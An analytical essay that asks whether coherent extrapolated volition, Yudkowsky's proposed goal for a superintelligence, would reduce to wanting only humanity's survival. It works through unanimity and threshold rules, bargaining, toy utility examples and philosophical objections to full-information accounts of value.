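# Would Coherent Extrapolated Volition Reduce to the Bare Survival of Humanity?

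## What coherent extrapolated volition is and how it could come out empty

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal people should give an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and better, and were more like the people they wish to be. It should then act on whatever those wishes have in common. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want under these conditions.

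One objection is that the procedure would produce almost nothing. Once the improved people had thought everything through and reshaped their own desires, the only wish left, or the only one they all shared, would be for humanity to go on existing.

### The problem CEV answers

Yudkowsky imagines that programmers have solved the engineering problem and can make a self-improving machine hold to a goal, but still have to choose the goal. Short lists of goals fail badly because human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a list of ten commandments omits most of them. A machine trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If a better list covers safety and freedom from pain but leaves out liberty, the result resembles *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from all harm but disregard everything else they love.

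The list may also include the wrong items. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page that sets out Yudkowsky's view, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers write down a question instead of any moral conclusions, and that the minds of living people supply the answer. He hoped this would also give the programmers no more say than anyone else, and give nobody a motive to fight over who builds the machine.

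### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. For example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, since he wants the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong.

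This is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the present Fred by a single fact. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different courses of study would probably lead him to different answers. But he already has wishes that bear on the matter. Even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that converts the solar system into paperclips.

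Identifying Fred's wish to avoid destruction takes hardly any extrapolation, while working out his ideal future in full takes a great deal. This partly explains why people use survival as their example of a wish that extrapolation would surely keep.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky's definition is, as he puts it, poetic, and he explains it one clause at a time. Four of the clauses change the person.

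- *Knew more* is the diamond case: correct the person's false beliefs and see what he then wants.
- *Thought faster* also covers thinking better. Someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.
- *Were more the people we wished we were* brings in what people want to want. Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts others, but in truth he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is no part of his volition.
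- *Had grown up farther together* rules out extrapolating each person alone, as if in a padded cell. People change one another's minds, and some of what makes them kinder comes from company.

Two more clauses cover cases where the improved people want different things. The machine should act *where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges*, so if humanity's future depends on choices people haven't made yet, it should leave the options open and wait. It should also act *where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*, that is, on wishes that add up across people. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent.

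The remaining clauses apply the procedure to itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* gives Fred a say in which of his desires count, before anyone asks what those desires imply. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows people's volition to rewrite or replace the procedure.

The clause about becoming the people we wish we were matters most for the objection, because it lets the improved Fred differ from the real one in his desires as well as his beliefs. If his desires can change, it is fair to ask which of them would remain.

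Yudkowsky also names three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, that limit how far the machine can rely on an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability: Fred might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction: if Fred gets the banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't get it he'll complain. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person it came from. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the wish. At medium distance, as with the verdict on murdering Steve, it would look obvious to him only after long education and argument. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. When spread and muddle grow too large, the machine must leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

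For most people the wish to go on living does well on all three measures. It is predictable and seldom contradicts itself, and nobody needs an education to understand it. But the wish not to be in agony does just as well, so the measures don't single out survival.

### An initial dynamic

Yudkowsky calls the extrapolating procedure a "dynamic", and CEV an "initial dynamic" because it runs first and works out what humanity would want to run next. The result might be a constitution, a legislative procedure or a different kind of superintelligence. If it turns out that people don't want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system shuts itself down. He separates the choice of an initial dynamic from the question of whether CEV would make a "Nice Place to Live", and admits that he was confusing the two when he first wrote the essay. For a nice place to live, he imagines a small set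 of background rules that people could learn and understand, replacing present rules such as the one that everyone ages and dies. He keeps those ideas out of the initial dynamic because they are guesses and a mistake built in at the start is hard to remove.

CEV could do little beyond preventing extinction even if people wanted much more than survival. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to apply "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave humanity's work to humanity. A machine acting on that guess would prevent extinction, perhaps do a few other things, and otherwise keep out of the way. Someone who saw only its actions might conclude that people wanted nothing except to stay alive, when in fact they wanted, among much else, to run their own lives.

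### Where the proposal stands now

The later account on Arbital still presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, provided its makers are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal. But it describes CEV as much too hard for a first attempt and says the first such machine should carry out some limited task. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism from Thomas Cederborg, who had shown that one way of bargaining over the result would give enormous power to a small group who sincerely wanted others to suffer. Yudkowsky added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt anyway. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes him on the meaning of "coherent": the machine may act only on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that cohere, which doesn't imply that they will.

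CEV still has defenders on that forum. In April 2026, habryka (2026) guessed in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that the vast majority of people, including those we'd call bad actors, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing, fulfilled beings. A reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), followed in May, and one participant in that discussion guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy even when they are under no pressure. These are guesses, and nobody can run the extrapolation to check them. The two sides disagree about whether the extrapolated wishes would be good, but neither expects them to be few.

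Research papers tend to mention CEV in order to depart from it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the framing because that framing implies that moral disagreement results only from misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses people would disown. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) keeps the shift from what people actually choose to an idealised target, but adds minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that apply whatever the extrapolated people want. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing while users and communities decide for themselves what flourishing is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human values define a unique, static target.

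The common worry in these papers is that people value too many different things. This differs from the fear that people would end up valuing almost nothing, but the two are connected because a procedure that acts only on shared wishes has less to act on the more people's wishes vary.

### The objection in five steps

No one appears to have published the survival objection as one complete argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from parts that different people have put forward.

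1. CEV acts only on wishes that extrapolated people share.
2. Reflection removes wishes that rest on error or on accidents of circumstance.
3. People who are able to edit their own desires need not keep any particular one.
4. Every other wish presupposes continued existence, so the wish for continued existence alone remains.
5. Therefore the output of CEV is "preserve humanity", and little more.

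The rule about sharing comes from Yudkowsky. The claim about reflection has a source in a LessWrong post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. *Objections* points out that nobody would watch a film they already knew, and that a forager who longs to be chief might have been a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances. Self-editing comes from the clause about becoming the people we wish we were, and Arbital makes it explicit by giving the extrapolated people a better ability to modify themselves.

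A passage in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) comes closest to the conclusion. The paper argues that human preferences don't add up to a consistent collective good, but that there is a common higher-level objective, which is that humanity should "persist or prevail". It relies on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Because this argument is about conflict between people's preferences, it doesn't support the steps on reflection and self-editing. It also supports the sharing step less than it might seem to. The theorem rules out a complete collective ranking that meets all the conditions, but CEV needs only some points on which people strongly agree. One of Arrow's conditions even requires the collective ranking to follow any preference that everybody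 shares.

The steps are independent, so a critic can accept one and reject the rest. For Fred alone, the requirement of agreement doesn't apply, and the result depends only on whether learning and self-editing would leave him with any wishes. For everyone together, even if learning removed nobody's wishes, people might share very few of them, and the requirement of agreement would then leave little. Or they might share many wishes and keep them all however much they learned, in which case only the power to rewrite desires could remove any.

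A toy case shows how much self-editing would have to do for the argument to work. Ann and Ben both want to live and to be free of pain. Each wants a temple to their own god on the one available hill. Both also want to avoid black cats, which they believe bring bad luck. Requiring agreement removes the wishes for temples, and adding knowledge removes the wish to avoid black cats. The wishes to live and to be free of pain remain. To leave survival alone, self-editing would have to remove the wish to be free of pain but keep the wish to live, and the fact that Ann and Ben *could* drop a wish is no reason to think they would.

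Some of the steps also partly offset each other. Yudkowsky expects people to agree more as they learn more, because many quarrels rest on different guesses about the facts. If he is right, reflection removes some wishes but leaves people sharing more of the others, so the requirement that wishes be shared removes fewer than it otherwise would.

The weakest point, I'd say on the reconstruction's own terms, is the special treatment of survival.

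If extrapolated people need not keep any particular desire, they need not keep the desire that humanity continue. The argument exempts that desire because all the others presuppose it. But that makes survival valuable only as a means to satisfying them (instrumental value), not for its own sake (final value). If the earlier steps have eliminated everything people wanted to live for, survival is no longer a means to anything, and if they haven't, survival is not the only wish left. One could reply that people value humanity's existence for its own sake, but that is a separate claim about human psychology and needs its own evidence.

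Arguing from what nearly every goal requires is reasonable. *Position* derives its floor of honesty and competence this way, and leaves room above it for many different values. But even if every wish depends on a certain condition, it doesn't follow that people wish only for that condition.

Extrapolation might not preserve even survival. *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (Armstrong 2013) imagines a man who repeatedly makes himself more altruistic, in stages that mostly seem to have reasons behind them, until he holds values his earlier self would reject. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that CEV shouldn't work like this. He also imagined a young AI asking him which transition to forbid and by what general rule, and he left that question open.

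### Three meanings of "empty"

Coherent extrapolated volition could come out empty by producing no output at all. Yudkowsky allows that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". The machine would then stop, and the world would face the same dangers as before. This differs from what the objection predicts, because the result would not include even survival.

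The output could also be a bare prohibition on extinction. The AI would prevent that one outcome and otherwise leave people to run their own lives, well or badly. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the toppings.

The alarming possibility is a goal that any surviving world satisfies equally well. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are preferred. Here the rule would be

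U(w) = 1 if humanity exists in world w, and U(w) = 0 otherwise.

The expected value of U is the probability that humanity survives. Suppose the machine can bring about either a free and happy world with a 99.8 percent chance of humanity surviving, or a world of miserable people locked in vaults with a 99.9 percent chance. It chooses the vaults, however happy the free world would be. Yudkowsky regards the future in *With Folded Hands* as lost, even though the robots in that story, unlike this machine, prevent pain.

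The outcome also depends on how strongly the machine optimizes. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to satisfice, meaning to settle for a good enough result. A machine that accepts some small risk of extinction can leave people free. If it must drive the risk as low as possible, it has a reason to interfere with anything that raises the risk, and a bare prohibition then starts to have the same effect as the goal that favors the vaults.

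The steps of the argument lead to different kinds of emptiness. Disagreement about how to live leads at most to the bare prohibition, because people who want conflicting things still want them, and the machine has no mandate to choose between them. Too much spread and muddle leads to no output. The indifferent goal would result only if people, after learning more and editing themselves, stopped caring whether the survivors are happy or wretched. No amount of evidence that people disagree can establish that they would.

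## Whether requiring agreement leaves only survival

The first step of the objection is that CEV acts only on wishes that extrapolated people share. How much this rules out depends on what counts as sharing. If every person must share a wish for it to count, very few wishes pass, and even survival might fail. More pass if it's enough that many people hold a wish firmly and few object. People who have no goal in common may still agree on how to divide the world between their goals.

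### If everyone must agree

The strictest version comes from gRR, in *All of gRR's Comments + Replies*, a page with one LessWrong user's side of a long argument under a post called "Holden's Objection 1". The boldest claim anyone could make for CEV, on this account, is that every person's extrapolated volition is the same. In case that is false, gRR offers something weaker. Write V(P) for what person P would want after extrapolation, and let

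Y = the intersection of V(P) over all living people P.

A wish belongs to Y only if every living person's extrapolated self has it. The weaker claim is that Y isn't empty. Under the proposal, the AI should pursue Y and interfere as little as possible with everything else. gRR thought Y would include the wish for humans to go on existing, and left open whether it would include anything more.

A commenter replied that people might one day agree on very few things, but that acting only on those "restricts the FAI to doing almost nothing" (FAI is friendly AI). The commenter preferred an AI that acted on more values, even if fewer people shared them. gRR was content with an AI that removed threats to humanity's existence and did nothing else until everyone's extrapolated selves agreed to more. Someone elsewhere in the discussion wrote that an AI that saved lives and otherwise interfered as little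 as possible would already have done excellently.

They disagreed most sharply about murder. An AI that only prevents extinction would, on a narrow reading, let half of humanity kill the other half, since the species would survive. gRR answered that if a majority wanted to kill a minority only because of false beliefs, their extrapolated selves wouldn't endorse the killing, and the AI would step in. If the extrapolated selves of 80 percent of people still wanted the other 20 percent dead, gRR wouldn't like it, but would rather the AI stayed out than forced one side's values on the other.

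The commenter objected that such a machine isn't modest at all. To keep humanity safe permanently, it has to watch everywhere and stop any later AI from becoming as powerful as itself, so it would do little good and limit the good that later machines could do. The objection seems right, since a machine that could stop a massacre but doesn't has in effect sided with the stronger party.

The intersection rule may not secure even survival. Counting one more person can shrink Y but never enlarge it, and a single person who sincerely wants humanity to end removes survival from Y. Someone in the thread mentioned the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. gRR replied that the group supports extinction mainly to prevent environmental damage, so its members don't want extinction for its own sake. Another commenter had known a person who said the universe would be better without humans. That commenter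 was willing to bet heavily that somebody in the world wants humanity to end.

gRR had two further answers. Believers who long for the end of the world are factually mistaken, so their extrapolated selves would drop the wish. And if no amount of knowledge could move a person's beliefs, that person's extrapolated volition would be undefined, and the AI could ignore it. This last move saves survival by taking people out of the count. As the commenter pointed out, somebody would have to build the test for leaving people out into the machine before it ran.

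The answer about believers assumes that extrapolation can completely change some people's minds. But if it can bring a man who longs for the apocalypse to want humanity to continue, it's hard to see why it couldn't also bring everyone to oppose torture. So requiring unanimity doesn't particularly support a survival-only result, since Y probably contains nothing if the extrapolation is weak and more than survival if it is strong.

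### Where to set the threshold

Yudkowsky never required unanimity. In one passage he imagines an approximate extrapolation showing, with 99 percent confidence, that 78 to 82 percent of people agree with some proposition. He thinks that might be enough for the machine to write its own successor.

Any threshold for agreement leads to a dilemma, which a commenter in the "Holden's Objection 1" thread described with two cases. If CEV requires too much consensus, a small minority who believe that death is good for people could stop the AI from curing ageing. If it requires too little, 99 percent of people could agree to kill the other 1 percent for fun and profit, and the AI wouldn't stop them. The same threshold can be too high for one question and too low for another. People's extrapolated wishes can't determine the threshold either, at least at the start, because the AI needs one before it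 can find out what those wishes jointly require.

One reply was that people could agree to leave each other alone. Far more people would accept that than a plan to make everyone immortal, and anyone who wanted to live forever still could. The commenter was unconvinced, because much of the world's population now believes in interfering with others, for example by converting them to their faith or keeping women subordinate. Nobody knows how many of these people would still believe in interfering after extrapolation, and surveys of shared values measure only what people want before it.

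The dilemma is worst for a rule that counts only how many people want something. If the rule also counts how strongly they want it, the 1 percent who are about to die have a far stronger wish than the people who would enjoy killing them. If the minority who approve of death are mostly confused about it, or care mainly about how they themselves die, their objection to other people's medicine carries less weight. Such a rule can give the right answer in both cases with the same threshold.

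### Rules that make it easier to say no

The 2004 essay contains rules roughly like these. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where the wishes are predictable, don't contradict themselves and meet no strong disagreement. Strong emotion and a settled philosophy both increase coherence, and a muddled objection reduces it less than a clear one does. He also says that coherence should be easier to counter than to create.

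A second set of rules concerns influence, or what the machine does about the wishes that cohere. Ruling out a narrow slice of humanity's possible futures takes less influence than steering humanity into one. The machine needs less consensus as the slice to avoid gets narrower, but more as the slice to aim for gets narrower.

Distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person who holds it, also weakens a positive instruction faster than a warning. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

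These rules favor a prohibition on extinction. Few people would firmly object to one, and because it is a veto, it needs less support than a plan to have everyone live in one particular kind of city. It is probably the wish most certain to pass under these rules.

But they favour other prohibitions too, such as bans on torture and slavery. Such prohibitions specify a good deal about how lives should go, even without a positive plan.

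It's also unclear whether preventing extinction counts as avoiding a narrow slice of the future. If you measure a slice by the number of ways matter could be arranged, nearly all possible futures contain no humans, so keeping humanity alive means steering into a tiny slice and would need an enormous amount of consensus. Yudkowsky presumably had in mind the futures people might plausibly choose or reach by accident, but he doesn't say how to measure them.

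Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky withdrew the rules, at least for the initial dynamic, the procedure that runs first. He had come to think that they made it too hard for people to get away from the programmers' first attempt. If every change needs a compromise, people have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He now thought a sufficiently strong win might have to be enough to rewrite the procedure entirely. He moved the rules on coherence and influence to his ideas for a "Nice Place to Live", and said they might appear in the initial dynamic only if they didn't create inertia or "require unrealistic unanimity".

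This removes much of the support that the 2004 text seemed to give the objection, but it makes the other half of the dilemma worse. Yudkowsky accepts as a real possibility that if 80 percent of humanity formed one coherent group and 20 percent another, the 80 percent might vote to disenfranchise the rest. When a questioner said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. He argued that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He guessed that the extrapolated people would add a bill of rights themselves. In case they didn't, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the outcome and can approve or stop it but not change it.

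So the machine Yudkowsky ended up describing is more likely to do too much on behalf of a majority than to only keep humanity alive.

### When wishes don't cohere

The extrapolation might show that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. Yudkowsky insists that the programmers mustn't then have the machine answer an easier question and call the result what humanity wants. He would allow a short search, though. The machine could extrapolate further, until people's medium-distance wishes agree with each other and their more distant selves don't veto them. If that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation, and if that failed too, it should give up.

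He limits the search because a long one would defeat its purpose. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen attempts to define CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect some agreement even in a world full of hatred. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up. If each half of humanity wanted to hurt the other, but everyone had at least a little general goodwill, the wishes to hurt would meet strong opposition and cancel, and the goodwill would remain because nobody opposed it. People would still want one another to do well, which is much more than wanting the species to survive. The argument depends on this goodwill existing, and Yudkowsky offers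 no evidence of how common it is.

On Arbital's account, people's wishes can fail to cohere on one question, such as pizza toppings, and still cohere on others. If they seem to cohere on nothing, the programmers have probably defined extrapolation badly. The page compares the problem to fetching juice for two people when you can carry only one kind. You bring a kind that both like. If there isn't one, you find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. You can therefore do more for two people with different tastes than keep them alive.

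### Three people with no goal in common

An invented example shows when disagreement leaves only survival and when it doesn't. In it, Ann, Ben and Cara are the only people alive. Ann wants to cover the world with gardens, Ben with racetracks and Cara with observatories. Each of them values extinction at 0 and bare survival at 1. Each values a world used entirely for their own favourite at 10, and a world used entirely for someone else's at 1.

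If the AI compares lists of what the three of them want, it finds survival on all three lists and nothing else. This is the result the objection predicts. But suppose it divides the world equally instead. Each person then has a third of a world worth 10 and two thirds of a world worth 1, which comes to

10/3 + 2/3 = 1 + 9/3 = 4.

All three think an equal split (4) is much better than bare survival (1), although each has a different favourite. Comparing their lists misses this agreement because nobody's list contained "divide the world in three". To find it, the AI has to compare how each person ranks whole worlds.

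Now suppose they also mind what the others do. Ann can't stand racetracks even if they are far away, and each person loses c for each of the two other uses that exists anywhere. The equal split is now worth 4 − 2c to each person, which is better than bare survival only if c is less than 1.5. At c = 2 the split is worth 0, no better than extinction, and all three would rather have bare survival.

They might also agree to draw lots for the whole world. The winner gets 10 and doesn't have to put up with the others' uses of it. Each loser gets 1 − c. Before the draw, this is worth (10 + 2(1 − c))/3, or 4 − 2c/3, to each of them.

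| Arrangement | Value to each person | At c = 0 | At c = 2 | At c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare survival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split | 4 − 2c | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| Lottery for the whole world | 4 − 2c/3 on average | 4 | 2.67 | 0 |

At c = 2 all three would choose the lottery over bare survival. Two of them would lose and end up in a world they value at −1, worse than extinction. It's doubtful whether a machine following Yudkowsky's essay should count this as agreement, since he wanted the machine to avoid what people's future selves would predictably regret. Above c = 4.5, the lottery too is worth less than 1 to each of them, and bare survival becomes the best outcome that all three can accept.

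Disagreement about ends leaves people with little to agree on only when they care enough about what others do. If Ann merely prefers gardens, she loses some land to Ben's racetracks. But if she can't bear a world with racetracks in it, she and Ben may be able to agree on nothing more than a truce.

Adding people makes the condition harder to meet. With n people, an equal split is worth 1 + 9/n − (n − 1)c to each, so for ten people it beats bare survival only if c is below 0.1. With billions of people, even a very slight dislike of each other's projects would make an equal split worse than bare survival. But the formula assumes that everyone minds every other project, and that a tenth of the world is worth only a tenth of the extra value of having all of it. Most people never hear of most other people's projects, and a person with a comfortable share may have little use for more.

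gRR made this last point about land, energy and money: people need only so much of them, so if there is enough for everybody there's no reason to fight. The replies were that resources can buy more time to live, and that people might want an unlimited amount of that. A reader's comment on the Arbital page draws a better distinction. Growth in resources does prevent conflict insofar as people just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world at large, and satisfying any of those takes resources that someone else wanted for something different. The comment is about competition for resources, and people who disapprove of each other's way of life are harder still to satisfy, because a bigger world doesn't make them disapprove any less.

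### Bargaining and the parliamentary model

If c is 0, many divisions are better than bare survival for all three people. Giving Ann half the world and the others a quarter each would be worth 5.5 to her and 3.25 to each of them. Requiring agreement isn't enough to decide between this and the equal split, so the machine also needs some way of bargaining.

Arbital suggests the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he designed for uncertainty between ethical theories that have no common measure. Each theory has a limited amount of influence, much of which can go toward a decision that matters greatly under that theory. In CEV, people's extrapolated wishes take the place of the theories. Arbital's example is animal welfare. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything they need, so a small group who strongly opposed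 it could prevent it. The same group could not prevent it under the intersection rule, because not everyone shares their wish. Bargaining therefore adds content that most people did not wish for but don't much mind.

The result depends heavily on what happens if the parties fail to reach a deal. In Bostrom's original version each of them then has a random chance of becoming dictator. This is the feature that Thomas Cederborg criticised, and the numbers in Arbital's note on his criticism show why. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is worth −100 to each victim, and that the best future anyone else would create is worth +1. Without a deal, an ordinary person can expect at most

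0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Getting nothing is worth 0, which is better than being harmed, so ordinary people would gain by giving the hostile 1 percent every resource in exchange for safety. They would end up with little or nothing beyond bare survival, even though 99 percent of people wanted good things for each other and could have agreed on a great deal.

The hostile group would lose this threat if the fallback, when the parties fail to agree, were a world in which everyone survives and nobody harms anyone. It could then no longer win concessions by offering not to harm others. But the programmers would have decided, before any extrapolation, that nobody may threaten harm, and CEV was supposed to spare them such decisions. This is still a far smaller decision than writing a full list of values, and without it the bargaining can go badly wrong. The discussion under *A problem with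 the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg's post about the parliamentary version, describes modifying that version as promising work. It also distinguishes this danger from the more familiar one of a machine that fails to do what its makers intended, because here the machine would do exactly that.

Another approach drops the requirement of agreement and has the machine add up everyone's utility. In the example with c = 2, bare survival gives a total of 3 and the equal split a total of 0. Giving the whole world to Ann gives 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so the machine would do that, and Ben and Cara would be worse off than if humanity had died out. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers machines that add up billions of utility functions, one for each person, and uses a thought experiment to criticise several ways of putting those functions on a common scale. Adding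 up utilities avoids an empty result, but it removes the protection that requiring agreement gives people.

Yudkowsky thinks that giving each person a share of the future to use as they like could make sense as a final arrangement but not as the initial one. Somebody has to decide how to divide the shares and how people in different shares may affect each other, and if everyone has only their own share, nobody can revise those decisions later. He starts with a collective procedure out of caution, because it can later choose to become an individual one but the reverse isn't possible. He admits that he is wrong to do this if libertarians are right about coercion.

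### Whose wishes count

The Arbital page on coherent extrapolated volition proposes extrapolating every living human and nobody else. The extrapolated selves of the living can choose to protect animals or extend the procedure to the dead. The proposal includes very young children and people who have never heard of AI, partly because they will live in the resulting future and partly because ignoring the powerless would be unfair.

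Infants are a problem for any rule close to unanimity. Yudkowsky suspects that a six-month-old, extrapolated purely from its own mind, might lack the complexity to want what adults would call being rescued. It might have no wish about humanity's future either. Under the intersection rule, one such infant would remove survival from Y. Under a rule that weighs agreement against opposition, the infant wouldn't affect the result, because having no wish is different from objecting.

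The comment on the Arbital page lists several alternatives to giving every living person equal weight, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. It denies that equal weight for the living stands out enough for everyone to settle on it. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it seems unlikely to win their cooperation.

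If CEV for everyone produced only survival, people would have a reason to leave others out. The commenter who argued with gRR expected the first team able to build such a machine to extrapolate only itself, because a small group with similar values would agree on much more. gRR replied that a team that credibly committed to everyone's volition would attract more resources and finish first. The commenter thought donors would prefer a team whose values were close to their own. Either could be right, but Yudkowsky hoped that nobody would have a motive to fight over who builds the machine, and that depends on the shared result being worth having.

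The opposite worry is that a majority agrees on something terrible. Arbital describes a case in which 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves. Under its remedy, the machine extrapolates everyone as usual, then accepts or rejects the result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If it rejects the result, it extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of their decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. It then checks the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes, and shuts down if they would still object.

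Leaving those parts out would probably also remove most of the people who want to create hells, and it would make agreement easier among those who remained. But the contributors would have a veto that nobody else has.

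## Whether knowing more would dissolve human values

The second step of the objection is that a person might have fewer and fewer wishes the more they learned, even if they never had to agree with anyone else. Learning does remove some wishes. Fred stops asking for box A once he knows that the diamond is in box B, but he still wants the diamond. He wanted box A only as a means of getting it. For the objection to work, learning more would have to make people stop wanting nearly everything they want for its own sake.

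### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described how facts alone might dissolve a person's values. In a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly brings to mind the available facts that bear on a desire, as vividly as possible and at the times when they could affect it. Nobody may praise, scold or reward the person, or appeal to authority, during the process. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

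The mechanism is conditioning. Suppose Ben grew up poor, learned to associate money with safety, and still can't bear to spend any now that he is rich. If he often pictures clearly that another thousand pounds would change nothing in his life, the association should weaken, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell when no food follows. Brandt was suspicious of desires based on false beliefs, desires that children absorb from the people around them, desires generalised from untypical cases, and cravings left over from early deprivation.

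That seems to cover much of ordinary life. People don't usually support a football club, or love the food they ate as a child, because they weighed the facts. But Brandt's test is whether a desire would fade, and a desire with an accidental origin may not fade. Ben may love his home town only because he was born there, yet every vivid thought of its streets pleases him and so strengthens the attachment. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if it survives the process, however odd it looks.

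The mechanism also doesn't favor the desire for humanity's survival over other desires. People don't need to learn to dislike pain, and vividly picturing agony tends to renew the dislike. The wish that humanity continue long after one's own death is more abstract. People learn it largely from others, and nobody lives to see it fulfilled. If Brandt's test left a person with only one desire, it would more likely be the desire to avoid pain than the desire for humanity to survive.

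Repetition could also remove a desire simply by exhausting the person. A nurse who vividly pictured every injury on the ward each morning might stop caring about the patients for this reason. Brandt's definition depends only on whether the desire survives, so a desire worn out by the exercise counts the same as one undermined by the facts.

### Can a fully informed self speak for the original?

Like several other theories, Brandt's account equates what is good for you with what you would want if you were fully informed. CEV is similar enough to these theories to share some of their problems.

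David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can be represented vividly in more than one way, and that which representation is used affects what people want. For example, a chart, a photograph and a patient's diary might convey the same facts about an operation but differ in how willing they make someone to have it. If so, there may be no single answer to what that person would want after representing the facts vividly.

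David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concerns facts about what different lives are like. To compare two lives properly, it seems, Ann has to know each from experience. But not knowing about the alternatives is part of what it is like to live as an Amish person who knows little of the outside world, and Ann can't have that experience while remembering a hundred other lives. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would have to recover all the memories to compare them, and it isn't clear that she would then judge the lives as she did when living them.

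Sobel also worried that the adviser might conclude that Ann would be better off dead. Many people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and a self with vastly greater knowledge and abilities might feel the same about returning to Ann's ordinary life. Her judgment would then reflect what she had become used to more than anything about Ann.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that a fully informed person must still have some personality, and that personality affects how experiences strike her. No one can appreciate both solitude as a hermit does and parties as a party-goer does. To appreciate every kind of life, a person would have to change so much that she'd have little reason now to accept her changed self's judgment about what is good for her.

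These objections are strongest when "fully informed" means knowing everything about every possible life. Fred needs only one fact to ask for the right box, and learning it doesn't make him a different person. Yudkowsky also has the machine measure "distance", which is how hard a wish would be to explain to the person it came from, and rely less on distant wishes. The problems Sobel and Rosati describe would therefore limit how far the machine should extrapolate. If it went too far, it would get advice from a stranger or several conflicting pieces of advice, which is different from finding that Ann has nothing left to want.

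### Learning where your values came from

Knowing more would include knowing more about the values themselves. In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it questioned an early justification for the proposal, that extrapolating from Archimedes and from a modern American should give similar results. That justification seems to assume that human values have changed over the centuries mostly through progress. They might instead have drifted, with people in each age approving of their own values.

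The commenter jimrandomh replied that people use many of the same mental processes to decide what is true and what ought to be done, and have become much better at deciding what is true. He proposed that a value is bad, and that we should reject it, if it exists only because of a historical accident and people's attachment to the status quo, and any society without it would reject it on hearing it explained.

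Another commenter asked whether what remained under that rule would be enough to be called a volition. cousin_it thought the rule would let people discard every value not directly linked to genetic fitness, and perhaps even those that are. This is close to the claim the survival objection depends on, because knowledge, rather than conflict with other people, would eliminate the values.

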